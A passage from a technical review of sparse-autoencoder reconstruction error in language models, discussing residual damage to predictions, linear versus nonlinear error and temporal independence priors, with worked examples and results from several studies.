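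Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tried to allow for this uneven spread. They moved an activation either towards another real activation or towards an artificial one, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving towards the real one changed the predictions sooner. They also found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. In one example, the KL barely rose until they had turned the activation by 40 degrees. They did not test SAE errors.

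They suggest that a network using superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference between features. A change spread thinly over many features would then have little effect, while a change of the same length concentrated on a few would not be suppressed. If that's right, an SAE that found the correct features and only misjudged their strengths could still do more damage than random noise.

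The earlier method moved $x$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to another activation $x_1$. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this also removes part of $x$, since the result is $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha x_1$. They instead scaled the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, to the chosen length and added it to $x$. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a mixture of features, and adding it doesn't systematically weaken $x$.

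| Change to the activation | What a comparison with the SAE's error tests |
|---|---|
| Shorten $x$ without turning it | Whether shrinkage explains the damage |
| Move in a completely random direction | Whether the error matters more than noise that is spread over all dimensions, including unused ones |
| Move towards another activation, $x_1 - x$ | Whether the error matters more than a change that also removes part of $x$ |
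| Add a difference of two others, $x_1 - x_2$ | Whether the error matters more than an equally long change of the kind that separates real activations |

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used completely random directions. The gap generally shrank with the new baseline, and at layer 6 it nearly disappeared for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably. In a forum write-up of the work (2024), Lee suggests that the reason could lie in the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves, but does not settle which.

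So "pathological" was probably too strong for the average SAE error in GPT-2 small. But the weaker claim, that the residual matters to the output, still holds and is more important for an auditor. At layer 6, deleting the residual does about as much damage as an equally long shift along directions in which activations actually vary, so the residual doesn't lie mostly in dimensions the network ignores. Lee and Heimersheim compared averages, so their new baseline also doesn't explain why the damage varies between tokens.

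### Why explaining more variance can make predictions worse

FVU is a poor guide to the damage partly because the network responds more strongly to some directions than to others. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the output is 0.1 times the first plus the second. An SAE that reproduces the first coordinate exactly but misses the second has an FVU of 1 per cent and a typical output error of 1. An SAE that reproduces the second coordinate exactly but misses a tenth of the variance of the first has an FVU of 10 per cent, but a typical output error of only 0.32.

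More generally, if an SAE changes the activation by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. FVU depends on $\delta$ but not on $g$. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, uses this to explain a result from Pythia, a family of open language models. With eight active features per token, an SAE explained 96 per cent of the variance at a middle layer of the 410-million-parameter model, but inserting its reconstruction raised the loss by about 76 per cent. In the 70-million-parameter model, the SAE explained only 81 per cent, yet the loss rose less, by 66 per cent. This comparison is weak evidence because the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the larger model did better in a later check with 32 active features and ten times the training data.

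A few high-variance directions can also take up features that an SAE needs for other things. On tokens with enormous values, the SAE in three of the models Delisle and Tan studied used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards reduced the damage to predictions by up to 44 per cent with the same number of active features.

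Another remedy is to train the SAE partly on the network's predictions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes adding a KL term to the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens, which cut the rise in loss by 20 to 50 per cent. Several versions of this fine-tuning gave similar improvements, but their gains weren't additive when combined, which suggests they were all correcting the same fault. Some of the damage in experiments like Gurnee's may therefore come from how researchers train SAEs rather than from concepts missing from the dictionary.

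### Replacing several layers at once

Anyone who wants to describe a whole network through its features has to replace many layers, and the errors then feed into each other. Let $F$ be the network's computation between two layers, $x_1$ the activation at the first and $e_1$ its residual. After SAEs have replaced both layers, the later activation differs from its true value by

$$\big[F(x_1) - F(x_1 - e_1)\big] + e_2'$$

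The part in brackets is the effect of the first deletion, carried forward to the second SAE. The second SAE then adds its own residual, $e_2'$, when it reconstructs an activation unlike those in its training data. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2 small, replacing an early layer's activations with SAE reconstructions tended to raise both the reconstruction error and the L0 of SAEs at later layers. The SAE at layer 9 got worse whichever earlier layer the experimenters replaced.

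Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) designed the SAEs in *ReSAE* for this situation. Because the residual stream carries so much forward, they fit a linear map from one selected layer to the next and train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. "Residualized" in the method's full name refers to this unpredicted part, not to an SAE's reconstruction error. To reconstruct the later layer, they pass the earlier layer's reconstruction through the map and add the later SAE's output.

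The Pythia-1.4B experiments replaced the activations of four layers with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs or ReSAEs, using 40 to 320 active features per layer. Ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 per cent of the variance, and ReSAEs 78 to 86 per cent. In one test, each SAE received activations from an undisturbed run, so one layer's error did not affect the next SAE's input. The model predicted better with ReSAEs at every setting, and with 320 features its loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. In another test, the layers were replaced in order during a single run, so errors could accumulate. ReSAEs then did better with 160 or 320 features, but ordinary SAEs did better with very few.

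The results on Gemma-2-9B were clearer. Replacing four to seven layers in order, with 160 active features per layer, raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs. A rise of 1.59 cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth, and a rise of 0.74 cuts it to about half. When ReSAEs worked from undisturbed activations, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, so letting errors accumulate made the damage more than ten times as large.

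The comparison isn't quite even, because a ReSAE's reconstruction of a later layer also uses features from the earlier selected layers. On Pythia, the reconstruction of the last layer could use up to four times as many active features as an ordinary SAE's, which may account for some of the advantage. Still, reconstructions that explained less of the variance gave better predictions.

Researchers also can't estimate the joint damage by adding up the damage from each layer. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, the joint rise in loss was far below the sum of the separate rises, especially with few active features. The first replacement may have already destroyed much of what the later ones would have. For ReSAEs with 80 or more features, the joint rise was much closer to the sum.

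### Unfamiliar activations

Deleting the residual gives the later layers an activation that the network might never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared 2,000 SAE reconstructions from a Llama 3 8B model with real activations. The reconstructions were further from the real activations than two sets of real activations were from each other. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features lack the plateaus found around real ones. Some of the damage could therefore come from the unfamiliar input, so the amount of damage may not show how much useful content the residual holds.

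One of Grant and colleagues' examples has the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)$$

in a network where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. They cancel, so only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the decision. Now suppose an SAE captures everything except $h_2$. For the activation (3, 3, −1, −1) the true output is −1, but deleting the residual gives (3, 0, −1, −1) and an output of 2. If the decision depends on the sign of $y$, the deletion reverses it, even though $h_2$ only ever served to cancel $h_1$.

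Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but Delisle and Tan found something similar inside SAEs. Groups of features jointly rebuild the dominant direction while their other components cancel, and deleting one feature seems to disrupt the cancellation. On average, 47 of the 50 GPT-2 features whose deletion did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE retrained from a different random start. When Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's strength with its value on another token where it was active, instead of zero, 83 per cent of the top 50 had a counterpart. The improvement was much smaller on Pythia-1.4B. A similar test for the residual would swap in the residual from another token, which would remove what was specific to the original token while keeping the activation somewhat more realistic than deletion does.

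A lack of damage can be misleading too. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which a change has no effect in some contexts but makes a different output easier to trigger. That output normally requires a signal of at least 1 from the context, but after the change 0.75 is enough. Detecting every such effect would require testing all possible contexts, which they call infeasible.

Even when the damage is real, KL doesn't show what information was lost. Gurnee notes that GPT-2 small represents a token's position in the text in about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need about 20 active features just to reproduce the position accurately. Losing some of that positional information could raise the KL as much as losing a sign of deceptive intent.

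## Predicting the residual from the activation itself

Deleting the residual shows that the network uses it, but not what it contains. To investigate its contents, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual from the activation in a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They used a linear map, which engineers would call a model error model, to test whether the two are independent. The map predicted a surprising amount of the residual, and they proposed that much of it consists of features the SAEs had not yet learned. The measurements look solid, but the interpretation is less secure, partly because almost any imperfect SAE would produce some of this predictability.

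### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. Dropping the early tokens probably also removed many of the enormous values that distort variance-based scores. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out just the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent.

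They fitted each regression to 150,000 randomly chosen activations and tested it on the other 97,000. The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. The study used 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B).

The first regression predicts the residual's squared length, $\|e(x)\|^2$, as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. The paper gives an $R^2$ of 70 to 95 per cent, which doesn't fully support the abstract's figure of more than 90 per cent. Even the lower end of that range seems too high for the first and last layers. For SAEs with an L0 near 50, the paper describes $R^2$ as low in the first few layers, about 80 to 95 per cent through most of the network, and falling steeply at the end. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active features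 or the model's loss, did much worse. Token identity did better than the activation in the first few layers but much worse later.

**The residual itself.** The second regression predicts the whole vector, $e(x) \approx Bx + c$, where $B$ is a matrix. $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 per cent and was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or a higher L0. The abstract summarises this as "about half". The score is an average over coordinates, which Shi and colleagues caution need not equal the share of the total variance explained. For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 99 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, and another has a variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.9, the average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the map explains only 11 per cent of the total variance.

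The third regression predicts a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a single number. This worked well for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, but less well as the difference in size between the SAEs grew. So larger SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor who finds a document that one SAE reconstructs unusually badly can't count on a larger SAE to fix the problem.

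### How much predictability to expect anyway

The second regression would have an $R^2$ well above zero even if the residual were uncorrelated with the reconstruction. In that case, the residual's correlation with the activation is $\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}$, so predicting the residual as a fixed fraction of the activation gives an $R^2$ equal to the FVU. A full linear map does at least as well.

The curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the layer 20 SAEs gives an FVU of about 0.31 at 16,000 features. A linear map should therefore explain at least 31 per cent of such an SAE's residual, whatever the residual is made of. The measured figure for an SAE of that size was about 50 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the measured figure is an average over coordinates and the 31 per cent minimum isn't, but it suggests that well over half of the measured figure comes from how an SAE's residual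 is defined.

The floor assumes that the residual and the reconstruction are uncorrelated, which seems about right for these SAEs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions need almost no rescaling to get the best fit, which implies that the residual is on average nearly perpendicular to the reconstruction.

Shrinkage could also make a residual predictable. Suppose an SAE finds every feature but returns $0.9x$ for an activation $x$. The residual is $0.1x$, which a linear map predicts perfectly, even though no concept is missing. This was a reasonable worry because Gemma Scope's reconstructions are 10 per cent too short. Engels and colleagues tested it by comparing the direction of the predicted residual with the direction of the activation. If the SAE had only shrunk every activation by a tenth, the cosine between the two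 would be 1. They found about 0.5, which means that only around a quarter of the predicted residual's squared length lies along the activation, so uniform shrinkage can't fully explain why the residual is predictable.

Uneven shrinkage could still pass this check. For example, if an activation has four equal entries, (1, 1, 1, 1), and an SAE always halves the first but gets the other three right, the residual is (0.5, 0, 0, 0). Its cosine with the activation is 0.5, a linear map predicts it perfectly, and again no concept is missing.

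The 10 per cent shortfall may come from the SAE missing part of the activation rather than from shrinkage. If a residual is perpendicular to the reconstruction and accounts for 19 per cent of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction accounts for the other 81 per cent, so its length is 90 per cent of the activation's. An SAE that misses part of the activation will therefore return too short a reconstruction even if it estimates every feature as well as it can.

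The random split may also inflate the score, because it divided each passage's 824 activations between the fitting set (typically about 500) and the test set (about 320). Part of the residual may be constant within a passage, for example because the SAE lacks a feature for the passage's topic. Since the activations have thousands of dimensions and there were only 300 passages, a linear map could learn roughly the average residual in each passage. It would then score well on other tokens from those passages, but knowing these averages wouldn't help it on new passages.

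This could add at most about the share of the residual's variance that stays constant within passages to $R^2$. If that share is a tenth, the true figure might be 40 per cent where the paper has 50. The third regression is barely affected, because a single multiplier can't memorise 300 passages. Fitting the first two on 200 passages and testing them on the other 100 would show how much their $R^2$ is inflated, and would take little effort.

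### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the residual into the part that the linear map predicts and the part that it doesn't:

$$e_{\text{lin}}(x) = Bx + c, \qquad e_{\text{non}}(x) = e(x) - e_{\text{lin}}(x)$$

Engels and colleagues call these linear and nonlinear error. They measure the second as a share of the activation's variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_{\text{non}}(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

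If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the linear map explains half of its residual, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. On individual tokens in a sample of 100, the linear error shrank with dictionary size, but the nonlinear error mostly didn't. At four other layers the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat, although Gemma Scope has few SAEs at those layers. Raising L0 also lowered the nonlinear FVU.

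A constant nonlinear error explains why larger dictionaries have less predictable residuals. Suppose the total FVU falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while the nonlinear part stays at 0.15. The linear part then falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and its share of the residual drops from a half to a quarter. If both trends continued indefinitely, the total would level off somewhat above the nonlinear error, so even an enormous dictionary would leave some linear error.

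The name "nonlinear error" is easy to misread as meaning that the network stores something in a nonlinear form. In fact it describes the SAE. Write $\mathrm{lin}(\cdot)$ for the best linear prediction from $x$. The best linear prediction of $x$ from itself is just $x$, so

$$e - \mathrm{lin}(e) = \big(x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\big) - \big(x - \mathrm{lin}(\mathrm{SAE}(x))\big) = -\big(\mathrm{SAE}(x) - \mathrm{lin}(\mathrm{SAE}(x))\big)$$

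The nonlinear error is therefore the nonlinear part of the SAE's reconstruction, with the sign reversed. A useless SAE that returned the same vector for every token would have no nonlinear error, because its residual could be predicted perfectly from the activation. A low nonlinear FVU is a good sign only if the total FVU is also low.

An ordinary concept can also end up in the nonlinear error. Suppose a dictionary has exactly the right direction for a concept whose strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the SAE drops any strength below 0.5. The residual then contains the concept only when it is weak. A linear function of the activation explains only 20 per cent of the variance of that residual, so the other 80 per cent counts as nonlinear error, even though the concept is linear and in the dictionary. This is a bit uncomfortable for an auditor, because a faint sign of something worrying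 could be lost this way.

### A model with three parts

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues write the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part. Feature $i$ has direction $y_i$ and strength $w_i$, and the strengths are mostly zero on any one token:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x)$$

They assume that an SAE with $m$ features learns the $m$ most common ones, imperfectly, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting the reconstruction leaves

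$$e(x) = \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}}$$

The last assumption is that no linear map can predict the introduced error. If the unlearned features and the dense part lie in their own directions, a linear map can predict them, and the nonlinear error consists only of the introduced error.

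This offers an explanation for the flat line. A bigger dictionary leaves fewer features unlearned, which reduces the linear error. At a fixed L0, the SAE still estimates about the same number of feature strengths on each token, so the introduced error stays about the same. The dense part also remains, so the linear error doesn't reach zero.

The nonlinear FVU fell as L0 rose. This fits the account less well, because an SAE that uses more features on each token has more strengths to get wrong and might be expected to introduce more error. The reason may be that, with a higher L0, more of the weak features survive the cut-off described in the previous example.

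Other work casts doubt on two of the model's assumptions. The artificial-data test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an SAE with $m$ entries may learn far fewer than the $m$ most common features. The model also assumes that an SAE can't learn the dense part. However, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs do learn meaningful dense features, and *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues) proposes that the dense part occupies only a few dimensions.

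### Why the size of the residual is predictable

The model also offers an explanation for the first regression. If the features in a vector $v$ have perpendicular directions of length 1, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths. A linear probe, which is a single direction $a$, can only add up the strengths themselves, each with a fixed weight:

$$\|v\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2, \qquad a^\top v = \sum_i b_i\,w_i$$

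Suppose each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. Then $w_i^2$ equals $s_i w_i$, so a probe with weights $b_i = s_i$ predicts the squared length exactly. If the strengths vary, the prediction is approximate. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between the predicted and true squared length is $6/\sqrt{44}$, or about 0.90, which gives an $R^2$ of 82 per cent. This is within the paper's measured range for residuals. (The paper prints the correlation as 0.73 because of an arithmetic slip under the square root.)

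Real feature directions overlap slightly, so Engels and colleagues tried the regression on SAE reconstructions, whose features they knew. The fitted probe lined up with each feature roughly in proportion to the feature's average strength, as the argument predicts. They conclude that residuals have predictable lengths because residuals consist mostly of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE hasn't learned.

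But the length of a residual can be predictable even if the residual is pure noise. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and the residual is random, with a variance in each dimension of 1 on prose and 4 on computer code. Its squared length would be about 1,000 on prose and 4,000 on code, with standard deviations of only about 45 and 180. If the activation has a direction for code, a linear probe could predict more than 99 per cent of the variance in squared length on a mixture of the two. The first regression is therefore good evidence that SAEs fail more on some kinds of text than on others, but much weaker evidence about what the residual is made of.

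### Checking the method with planted noise

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Engels and colleagues tested the split on artificial activations whose makeup they controlled. They used the reconstructions from a layer 20 SAE with 16,000 features as the activations. Each reconstruction is a sparse sum of known directions. They passed the reconstructions back through the same SAE and created each kind of error deliberately. They masked some dictionary entries to imitate unlearned features, added random noise to the artificial activations to imitate a dense part, and added noise to the SAE's output to imitate introduced error.

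The table gives the correlation between the amount of noise they added and the amount that the method estimated.

| Where they added noise | Estimated dense part | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| To the activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| To the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method clearly works on this data, but the data consisted of directions that an SAE had already found, which are probably the easiest kind to separate.

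The method failed a second test. Engels and colleagues built 4,000-dimensional vectors from a set of 100,000 random directions, using about 100 at a time and some much more often than others. They masked some of the directions and added no noise, so unlearned features were the only source of error. If the method worked, a linear map should have accounted for all of it. But the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear map together dipped when they masked an intermediate number of directions, which means the method measured nonlinear error that wasn't there. They say this isn't very surprising, because earlier studies had found random vectors to be a poor substitute for real activations.

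Superposition could also be responsible, and real networks seem to have a lot of it. In the earlier example, a single number stores concept A by going up and concept B by going down. An SAE that has learned only A will reconstruct the positive values and return zero for the negative ones, so the whole residual comes from the missing concept B. If the two concepts are rare, equally common and equally strong, a linear map explains about half of that residual. The method would classify the other half as nonlinear error, even though it also comes from B. The nonlinear part of a real residual could therefore contain missing concepts too.

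### Do the two parts behave differently?

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to see whether the two kinds of error differ. They first repeated the length regression on each kind and found that the squared length of the linear error was noticeably more predictable than that of the nonlinear error. They take this to mean that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. The comparison favours the linear error, though, because that error is a linear transformation of the activation, whose own squared length was almost perfectly predictable. Some of that predictability may carry over.

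Next, they took a layer 20 SAE whose linear and nonlinear error were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. They also had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 random features from each SAE based on examples, then use each description to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the SAE trained on linear error.

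Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. A sparse dictionary explains 41 per cent of the nonlinear error with features that are nearly as easy to describe, which would be odd if that error were mostly a by-product of bad estimates. The nonlinear error may contain traces of familiar features left by misjudged strengths, or it may contain missing concepts, as in the superposition example. These tests can't distinguish between the two.

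They also measured how each part affects predictions by adding one part at a time back to the reconstruction. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little more from the linear error. So leaving out the nonlinear error makes predictions worse, but this doesn't prove that the network stores information in it. If an SAE overestimates a feature by 1, the residual contains −1 of that feature, and adding it back improves the predictions just by undoing the SAE's mistake.

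The result with a better encoder is harder to explain with the theory. Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the features and strengths that best reconstruct each activation. With the same number of features per token as before, this lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. If the encoder caused most of the introduced error, a better encoder should have reduced it. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search fixed only "easy" linear errors such as shrinkage. The remaining introduced error might come from wrong directions in the dictionary or from the limit on the number of features, neither of which gradient pursuit can change.

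Finally, they tried to predict the later SAE's errors from SAE outputs for earlier parts of the network, namely the previous layer's residual stream and what attention and the MLP add to it. These outputs predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and 6 to 10 per cent of the whole residual. That might be useful for circuit diagrams, but it leaves most of the residual unexplained.

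The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted far more, about 50 per cent of the nonlinear error. The paper warns that this figure may mislead because the formula for nonlinear error includes the reconstruction. The nonlinear error is part of the reconstruction with its sign reversed, so a sizeable correlation between the two is to be expected.

### Predictable error and missing concepts

If much of the linear error comes from unlearned features, training an SAE on a narrower domain should reduce it, because a dictionary of the same size then has fewer concepts to cover. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and applied the same three measures at layer 20. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than Gemma Scope's, and the size and direction of the residual were both less predictable from the activation.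 Gemma Scope's SAEs again left substantial linear error, which partly replicates the original finding.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their SAEs captured medical features that a general dictionary misses. That seems likely, but the fall in the residual's predictability is weak evidence for it, because the floor on $R^2$ falls with the FVU. If the FVU drops from 0.30 to 0.12, so does the minimum $R^2$ for any SAE. They also report a higher nonlinear FVU and describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. Since the nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, a higher value means that the nonlinear error grew while the total error shrank. Specialised training apparently didn't reduce the nonlinear error, and may have increased it.

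Even a perfect prediction of the residual wouldn't identify the missing concepts. The regression produces a matrix showing which directions the SAE reconstructs badly, but those directions are unlabelled, and many different sets of concepts could produce the same matrix. To separate the concepts, a researcher would need another sparse decomposition, which would leave its own residual.

The map can also predict a missing concept from a known one. Suppose an SAE has a feature for French but none for Quebec, and the model represents Quebec mostly in French text. Unless the two directions are easy to separate, the map will use some of the French direction to predict Quebec. The predicted residual will contain a small Quebec component on tokens about Paris, and a researcher who reads it as a list of missing concepts would mistakenly find Quebec there.

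Rare concepts are a more serious problem, because least squares also minimises an average error. If a hidden behaviour occurs on one token in 100,000, the 150,000 activations used for fitting would contain one or two examples of it. The map could then explain half of the residual on ordinary text and still have learned nothing about that behaviour.

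## Checking the residual against earlier tokens

Engels and colleagues compared the residual with the activation on the same token. An engineer would also check whether earlier data predict the residual, because if they do, the model has usually missed something. This check is well suited to SAEs, which process each token separately even though the topic, language and purpose of a text last for many tokens. The closest thing to a published test found that earlier features predict a real but small part of the residual, less than 1 per cent.

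### The assumption of independence

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what an SAE assumes about time by reading its training objective as a probability. Write $x_t$ for the activation on token $t$ and $f_t$ for its feature strengths. Over a text of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t - \mathrm{SAE}(x_t)\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f_t)\Big)$$

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising $e$ to the power of minus the sum, which turns the sum into a product. If the errors are Gaussian noise, the error terms become (up to scaling) the probability of the activations given the features. The penalty terms become the prior, which is the probability of a set of feature strengths before anyone has looked at the activations:

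$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(f_t)}$$

The prior is a product of factors of the same form, one for each token, so it treats the tokens as independent draws from one distribution. A "French" feature that is active for 100 tokens in a row is as probable as the same 100 activations scattered across unrelated documents. The argument also covers TopK SAEs, which replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features per token. It applies slightly less strictly to BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch, but the order of the tokens still makes no difference.

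An SAE can still use its French feature 100 times in a row despite the prior. If every activation clearly contains French, leaving the feature out would increase reconstruction error too much. The prior matters in close cases, such as when a faint French signal competes with something else for the last free place on a token. A person would guess French because the previous 50 tokens were French, but the SAE has no access to those tokens.

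The same prior implies that every position in a text needs about the same number of features. Lubana and colleagues checked this by estimating how many directions the activations use at each position, with the formula $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of the activations' squared length along principal direction $i$. Activations spread equally over 50 directions would score 50. The estimate rose steadily with position in real text, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. This may explain why Gao and colleagues found later tokens harder to reconstruct. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports the same trend for its residual stream SAEs, whose error rises from close to zero and levels off gradually.

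### How much of an activation comes from the context

Lubana and colleagues also found that activations 5 to 20 tokens apart resemble each other, and that how closely they do depends on the position in the text. A mixture of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current one.

That figure comes from choosing the best mixture after seeing the current activation, so it does not measure how well earlier activations predict the current one. With 500 vectors, some success is automatic, since even random ones would capture about 22 per cent of an activation spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. A network trained to build the current activation out of earlier ones explained only 29 to 40 per cent of the variance, and it still used the current activation to decide which earlier tokens to draw on.

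The proposed method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder describes what is left after subtracting it. Together, the two parts explained 73 to 79 per cent of the variance, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part accounted for roughly three-quarters of the reconstruction's length but only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, probably because much of it hardly changes from token to token.

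Lubana and colleagues also separated the slowly changing half of the activations from the quickly changing half and scored how closely different codes matched each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard SAE features scored about 0.36 on the slow half and 0.54 on the fast half, while the predictable part scored 0.75 and 0.18. Standard features therefore lean towards whatever is new on each token, which suggests that ordinary SAEs neglect slowly changing information.

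None of this tests the residual yet. The novel part consists mostly of features, and Temporal Feature Analysis leaves a separate residual of 21 to 27 per cent of the variance. The method assumes that the novel part is independent over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false but leave the question to future work. A whiteness test could check the assumption.

The argument also applies to images. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling an image's patches leaves an SAE's training loss unchanged. Yet a patch's neighbours explain more of its activation than an equal number of random patches from the same image. An SAE that took neighbours into account recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, but it reconstructed fine detail somewhat less well.

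### Predicting the residual from earlier features

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to the engineers' independence test. They studied one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest a small dictionary inside a larger one). They first measured how long a feature's direction stays prominent after the feature activates. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is how far the activation extends along feature $j$'s direction, its persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

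$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

Suppose $p_j$ averages 1 over all tokens and 5 on tokens where the feature is active. If it averages 2 ten tokens after an activation, the persistence at that lag is $(2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$. In ordinary documents, the typical feature's persistence was still above zero after 512 tokens. It fell with the lag $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$, compared with about $\tau^{-0.9}$ in control texts that joined sentences from different documents. At those rates, persistence at a lag of 64 tokens is 26 per cent of its one-token value in ordinary documents and 2 or 3 per cent in the control texts.

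Persistence in the activation doesn't imply that the SAE has missed anything, since its features could be capturing all of it. The second experiment therefore tests the residual. It adds a correction to the reconstruction, based on the features from $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_t = \mathrm{SAE}(x_t) + W_{dec}\,(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau})$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each feature's earlier strength by that feature's weight. If the French feature had a strength of 5 on the previous token and a weight of 0.1, the correction adds 0.5 times the French direction. The correction is a linear model of the residual that takes earlier feature strengths as input. Luo and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 documents and used 100 others to measure how much of the squared residual the correction removed.

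| Model and SAE | Removed at lag 1 | Removed at a longer lag | Positive weights at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 76% |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 91% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 80% |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 82% |

As a control, they refitted the weights using earlier features from the shuffled text, keeping the same residuals as targets. The correction then made the reconstruction very slightly worse, so the gain depends on the actual preceding text.

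The effect is tiny, though. The Gemma SAEs leave about 27 per cent of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4 per cent of that recovers about a thousandth of the total. But the correction uses only one lag at a time and one weight per feature, and a feature can add back only its own direction, so the figures are best read as a minimum for what earlier tokens could predict. In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues let each earlier feature also add the directions of eight others. Choosing the eight closest directions helped more than choosing the eight features that most often occurred nearby, which suggests that the useful information lies mainly along each feature's own direction.

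### What the lagged correlation means

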